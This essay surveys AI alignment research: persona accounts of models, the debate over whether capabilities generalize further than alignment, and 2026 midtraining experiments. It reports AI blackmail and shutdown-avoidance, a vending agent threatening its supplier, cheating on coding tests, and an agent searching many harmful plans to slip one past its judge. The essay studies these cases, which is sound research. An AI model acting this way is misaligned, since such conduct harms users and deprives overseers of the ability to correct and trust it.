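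So far there is little sign of a shoggoth, an agent behind the Assistant character with goals of its own. Outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly continue text much as pretrained ones do, with no apparent goals. But the simplest operating-system view, in which the model simulates characters neutrally, is also wrong. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who would flip a coin to choose between a task the model liked and one it disliked. When the model completed the message, it chose the side that led to the task it liked 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The pretrained version usually gave the two sides about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had somehow influenced text that was supposed to come from the user.

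A third possibility is that the model has learned a simple rule for switching between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could play a character who lies or switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the system deceives users even though none of its characters is lying, so checking the characters for honesty would not reveal the problem.

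A blackmail threat does the same harm whether the model is enacting a character or "really" has a goal, but the distinction helps predict what the model will do next. Unlike a goal of the model's own, an enacted goal should weaken when the cues that prompted it disappear. But a model that kept enacting the same goal in every setting and found ways around obstacles would meet any behavioral definition of pursuing that goal.

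Goals that a model pursues by acting out a character may be easier to correct. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% with just 120 examples of good code. However, Evans's team found that such repairs can hide the misalignment, which often came back when a prompt resembled the original bad training data.

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic speaking in a personal capacity, argues that strange behavior on some unfamiliar inputs is far from enough to cause a catastrophe, which would require the AI to seek power on the inputs that matter. This is a fair reason not to treat every oddity as a warning of disaster. But the persona account makes it less reassuring, because the situations that matter most, such as an AI learning that people plan to shut it down, are also the ones in which fictional AIs most often turn on people.

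## Whether capabilities generalize further than alignment

An AI that behaves well after training might stop doing so once it becomes much more capable. Some researchers expect this as a general rule because they think capabilities (how well a system can achieve things) generalize further than alignment (how closely its aims match what its developers intended). On this view, a system far enough from its training would still plan skillfully but no longer for the intended ends, much as the CoinRun agent ran skillfully past the coin. This assumes that skills survive far from training, which the hot mess theory gives some reason to doubt.

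### Why skills might outlast intended aims

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute each argued in 2022 that capabilities generalize further than alignment, Soares in a post titled *A central AI alignment problem*. The argument starts from the observation that many different tasks teach the same general skills. An agent that repairs software, runs a shop or plays a strategy game does better if it notices its mistakes and plans ahead. Soares compares these skills to a well that a system can slide into from many starting points.

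Experience also corrects false beliefs. Byrnes (2025), reviewing the debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes Yudkowsky's version of this premise: "reality hits back at your wrong predictions." If an agent expects a bridge to hold and the bridge collapses, the prediction was wrong, whatever the agent wanted the bridge for. Training can then adjust the weights that produced the error.

Nothing comparable corrects an agent's goals. An agent with the wrong goal need not make any false predictions, and it loses reward only in training cases where that goal and the intended one lead to different behavior. Soares calls the system's goal a "free parameter" of the well.

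The last premise is Soares's forecast that some AI will eventually generalize well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without much specific training, just as humans reached the moon although evolution never selected for rocket engineers. Soares calls this transition the "sharp left turn". It doesn't require an AI to redesign itself, since humans overtook other animals without understanding their own brains.

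Soares also expects the new skills to undermine whatever restraint training had produced. In an invented example, a company called OpenMind trains an AI in video games. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, to leave the landscape of Minecraft mostly intact, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. But once the AI can plan in the real world, it can work out that being shut down would prevent it from achieving almost any goal, which gives it a good reason to stay running. Soares expects the AI to act on that reason despite having learned to let characters remove it from a game.

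The premises about feedback explain why training constrains goals less than skills, but they don't show that the goals will be wrong. If an AI wanted what its developers intended, better planning would help it achieve that goal, and it would have a reason to protect the goal. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption that developers will get the goal at least slightly wrong and that the error will matter more as the AI's options multiply.

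### The comparison with human evolution

Soares's main evidence for that assumption is human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on more of their genes, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which helped them do that at the time. Human skills came to work far beyond the conditions they evolved in, but people didn't adopt spreading their genes as a goal, even after they learned what genes were. They went on enjoying food and sex, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

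Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison with human evolution. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and Pope argues that humans advanced suddenly because they became able to pass on ideas in bulk. Language models already learn from vast amounts of human writing, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump from them. Pope's *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* adds that evolution shaped human learning only indirectly, through the genome, whereas developers train the whole AI system directly.

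On this view, the closest human counterpart to AI training is a single lifetime of learning. People then learn to like ice cream because sweet food rewards them, so their liking it is not an example of training that failed to carry over. Developers could avoid that particular problem by not rewarding behavior they don't want.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, replies that explaining one episode of human history doesn't make evolution useless as evidence about anything else. That standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. His objection is fair, but a single case that differs from AI training in several important ways is still weak evidence for a general rule.

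Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He instead imagines a designer called Ev who created humans 100,000 years ago. Ev gave them brains that learn and drives such as a taste for sugar, tested them in the Africa of the time, and left. If Ev returned today, he would find ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress appetite. The drives are the same, but people have used their growing knowledge to create options that Ev never tested. AI developers are in a similar position when they choose what to reward and leave the system to learn the rest.

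Whether Ev should be disappointed is unclear. Byrnes summarizes a reply from Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that humans have not died out, still have children and may one day settle other planets. Byrnes answers that readers can give a fictional designer whatever intentions they like, but that Ev would certainly be surprised. That is a weaker conclusion than saying Ev failed, but it is still worrying for developers who get only one chance to choose the goals of a very powerful system.

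### How an agent repairs its own mistakes

In August 2026, Lucius Bushnaq published a version of the argument, written at the AI company Goodfire, that depends much less on evolution. Suppose a model learns in training that the answer to a logarithm problem almost always starts with 2. This could happen if most of the problems involved three-digit numbers, since their base-10 logarithms all start with 2. Later the model needs the logarithm of 5,000, which is about 3.7, and out of habit answers 2.7. That is the logarithm of 500, so every calculation that uses the result is off by a factor of ten. If the model is simulating a bridge in a storm, the simulation makes no sense, and a capable model will look for the error and fix it, even if no developer knows about the habit.

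Suppose developers try to teach a model to be nice, but the people rating its answers also reward flattery a little. The model comes to value seeming nice and making users depend on it. It may later notice this, but it won't find a failed simulation showing that the desire is wrong. Any decision to change the desire will depend on what the model already values, so it might drop the flattery, drop the niceness, or blend the two into something new. Bushnaq sees the same asymmetry in people. They try to calm their nerves before a mathematics test because they want to do well, but they feel no need to give up condoms, even though using them conflicts with evolution's "goal".

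Bushnaq also argues that flawed training damages aims more than skills. If developers accidentally trained a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, it would still learn something useful. But a model with humanlike concern for others might stop to wonder whether solving ten million calculus problems was the best use of its time, and so score slightly below a model that cared only about solving them. Training could therefore select the wrong aims even in familiar situations.

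The contrast between skills and aims is real, but it has exceptions. Agents correct their skills only when they notice a mistake. The vending agent that threatened its supplier never noticed its mistake, and Claude Mythos 5 explained away evidence that it had made one. Aims do get some outside correction as long as people are watching. For example, users complain about a manipulative assistant, and its developers can retrain it.

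A model might also want to have the values its developers intended, and would then treat a mismatch as an error to fix. Bushnaq accepts this, but points out that developers would first have to instill that desire firmly enough for it to take priority over the model's other desires. This would be a smaller task than getting every value right, and much of the disagreement about alignment is over whether developers can do it.

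### Why alignment might reach further than skill

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued the opposite in 2024, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, mainly because judging is usually easier than doing. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can quickly check that 83 × 97 is correct. Byrnes gives an example involving values, in which someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. An AI's sense of what people want could therefore extend well beyond what the AI can do.

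Millidge finds support for this in how developers train language models. They often use a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and build it by adding a small component to a much larger language model. This works well, which suggests that the larger model already represents most of what is needed to predict those ratings. Children also know what they want long before they can get it. And a judge can treat an option as bad when unsure about it, whereas an agent with a task to complete can't avoid every uncertain step.

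Text is also full of information about human values, because people discuss them constantly. This is a strong reply to the claim that nothing corrects an AI's picture of what people want. A model that misunderstands what people find cruel will mispredict what they write, and pretraining will correct it, just as it corrects a mistake about bridges. Models also have more to go on than Ev's humans, who had only a few crude drives. A reader of Byrnes's review says that models learn from court rulings, philosophy books and millions of personal stories, and that some developers also train them on detailed written rules.

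One of Millidge's supporting points is now much weaker. In 2024, AI agents struggled with long tasks, which suggested that acting was much harder for them than judging. Agents can now finish much longer tasks, so the gap between the two skills has narrowed considerably.

Millidge also acknowledges that an agent might exploit weaknesses in the model that judges it. Suppose a judge mistakes one harmful plan in 10,000 for a good one, and its mistakes are independent. It will almost always be right about any single harmful plan. But if an agent searches through 100,000 harmful plans for one that the judge approves, its chance of finding at least one is

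1 − 0.9999^100,000 ≈ 99.995%.

A judge that is good enough for ordinary use may therefore be far from good enough to guide a powerful search. Keeping the agent close to familiar plans would reduce the problem, but it would also make a very capable agent less useful.

### Knowing human values and acting on them

Pretraining corrects a model's beliefs about human values, but this doesn't by itself make the model act on those values. Soares had already made this point about models that answer moral questions well. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that is no reason to expect a more intelligent chimpanzee to give up its hunger once it understood genetics. Millidge's argument holds only if a system's judgments about what people want also determine what it does. An agent could be built that way by having it score each plan for human approval before acting. Millidge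 admits to not fully understanding how to instill values in the parts of a system that act without such planning.

Today's agents can know a rule without following it, as AISI's replays of Mythos 5's attack showed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) produced a similar gap between knowing and following under controlled conditions. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model reads many documents, here about how an AI should behave. The researchers invented a world in which AIs assign ships to trade routes, and had the open model GLM-4.5-Air read 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a fair-trade charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice.

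When profit and the charter later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The documents had determined which motive it learned from ambiguous examples. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones where the AI chose profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, this second model could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as the first, so someone who only talked to the two models could not have told which one would break the rules.

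The 2% result makes more sense given that those 164 examples were the only ones in the fine-tuning that distinguished the two motives. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was likewise enough to change what most agents pursued. This sensitivity could let developers correct a wrong motive with a few well-chosen examples, but it is dangerous when they don't know which of their examples reward the wrong thing.

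A model's knowledge and conduct can also improve together. Kutasov and colleagues trained a series of experimental models on documents about Claude's constitution, and the models that remembered its content best also tended to blackmail least often.

### Autonomy and supervision

Byrnes suggests the two sides disagree partly because they are imagining different systems. Optimists imagine an AI working with people who learn about each new option as it comes up and can give feedback on it, while pessimists imagine an AI that makes discoveries on its own for a long time. For example, a human bookkeeper can tell an office agent whether to use a cheaper payment service it has found. But if the agent ran the firm alone for ten years, it might face choices about technologies and business practices that nobody had considered when it was trained.

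For Byrnes, the answer depends on whether an AI can come up with ideas, pick out the good ones and keep building on them. Mathematicians can do this, so a group of them locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. Each discovery also changes the discoverer's situation, so an AI that worked this way would keep moving further from its training. Its skills would hold up because logic and experiment work everywhere, but nothing similar would support its aims unless people kept checking them.

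In early 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available models mostly couldn't select good ideas and build on them permanently. This is less true now, since the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem built on one another's results. But they relied on a computer program to check their proofs, and no program can check a legal strategy or a moral argument in the same way. People manage in such fields by developing a sense of which ideas are coherent, and Byrnes expects future AIs to do so too.

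Under this reconciliation, how well alignment holds up depends on how much an AI's options change between one human check and the next, so capabilities need not always generalize further than alignment. Developers can partly control how much those options change. Byrnes is still pessimistic, because he expects people to build AIs that work without such checks. He thinks an AI's good motives might survive long periods of independent discovery, for instance if developers managed to make a specific concept its explicit goal, but he knows of no precedent that shows what would happen.

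### How far trained alignment reaches

Several experiments in 2026 measured how well alignment training carries over to situations it didn't cover. The least encouraging is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which used a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs chose to behave well. A second copy was trained on the same number of documents in which AIs behaved badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

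On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the copy that had read about good AIs scored best and the one that had read about bad AIs scored worst, as expected. The difference was smaller on questions from a safety textbook. In open-ended chat tests, these two copies scored about the same on five of seven evaluations, and the copy that had read about bad AIs did better on one of the other two. On agentic tests, average scores did not differ significantly among the three copies. The documents thus had less effect as the tests became less like them.

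Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, got much larger effects by combining documents with demonstrations. In a small experiment, they trained two copies of a model to express the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

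They then tried to reduce blackmail and similar misconduct by agents that discover they may be replaced. The documents discussed a specification that explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The demonstrations were short chats without tools. The table gives the average rate of misconduct for two open models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
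| Before the added alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to this result. OpenAI may have seen so little effect because its models were never trained on demonstrations of good behavior after the documents. Later training also seems to matter. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, but they rewarded harmless behavior, whereas OpenAI rewarded correct answers. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, so Li and colleagues caution that the advantage of adding documents might disappear in models with far more reasoning training.

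Explaining the reasons for a rule helped too. Models that Li and colleagues taught bare rules sometimes twisted them to justify harmful acts. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. Detailed rules also reduced misconduct overall, so the result doesn't show that developers can do without them.

Training an AI on the exact situation of concern seems to carry over poorly to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in their tests. Misconduct in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the tests, and the model then almost never committed blackmail in them. But in situations very different from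 the tests, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on the near-copies. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The most encouraging results come from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, this one did better on 44 of 53 independently designed tests and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

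In a stricter experiment, all of the added conversations were about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, though it still cheated often. The gains depended on the reward, since the mixed-subject conversations produced no significant gains when the researchers rewarded general helpfulness instead. The model trained on all subjects also refused more often than the comparison model, in 23.9% of test cases versus 13.2%, but it did better even when neither model refused.

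These results count against the idea that alignment training teaches models only narrow habits. They are the reverse of emergent misalignment, and they fit the view that training adjusts a general character. But that character may be easy to change. Baines and colleagues' model stopped following its charter after a few contrary examples, and it also learned rules incompletely. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, reading about the charter beforehand raised compliance with the other two only from 19% to 53%. In a larger version of the open model Gemma 3, compliance rose from 26% to 37%.

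### Why tests of current models do not settle the claim

None of these experiments directly compares how far skill and alignment generalize. A direct test would give a model tasks less and less like its training and measure at each step whether it could still do them and whether it still pursued the intended aim. Researchers have done something like this in simple games, but for language models it is hard even to define how far a task is from training. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that tests of lying, cheating on coding tasks and false medical claims look very different but may all depend on one tendency toward honesty. If so, their model succeeded because the tests were less unfamiliar than they seemed.

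These tests also use situations that people have already thought about. People have condemned blackmail and faked results many times in the text used for pretraining. A much more capable AI might face choices that no one has written about, because it had just invented the technology that made them possible. Kutasov and colleagues applied their methods to every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, but they have no systematic evidence about how the methods will work as models become more capable.

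Good results on measures of alignment would not change Soares's mind, because he predicted that AIs would keep improving on them before the sharp left turn, creating a false sense of security. He concedes that this leaves sceptics with little reason to change their minds until it is too late. Good results don't support his theory either, although it allows for them. Soares mentions two other possible sources of evidence: a better scientific understanding of intelligence, or AIs that pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn.

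A reader of Byrnes's review hopes that gradual progress will make the problem manageable. If each generation of models were only slightly more capable than the last, developers could find what was missing from one generation's training and add it to the next. Byrnes replies that an AI could also improve between generations. Humans have gone from making stone tools to making nuclear weapons in 100,000 years with essentially the same brains. An AI that learned in this way could change greatly after testing, so its developers would have to keep testing it for as long as it kept learning.
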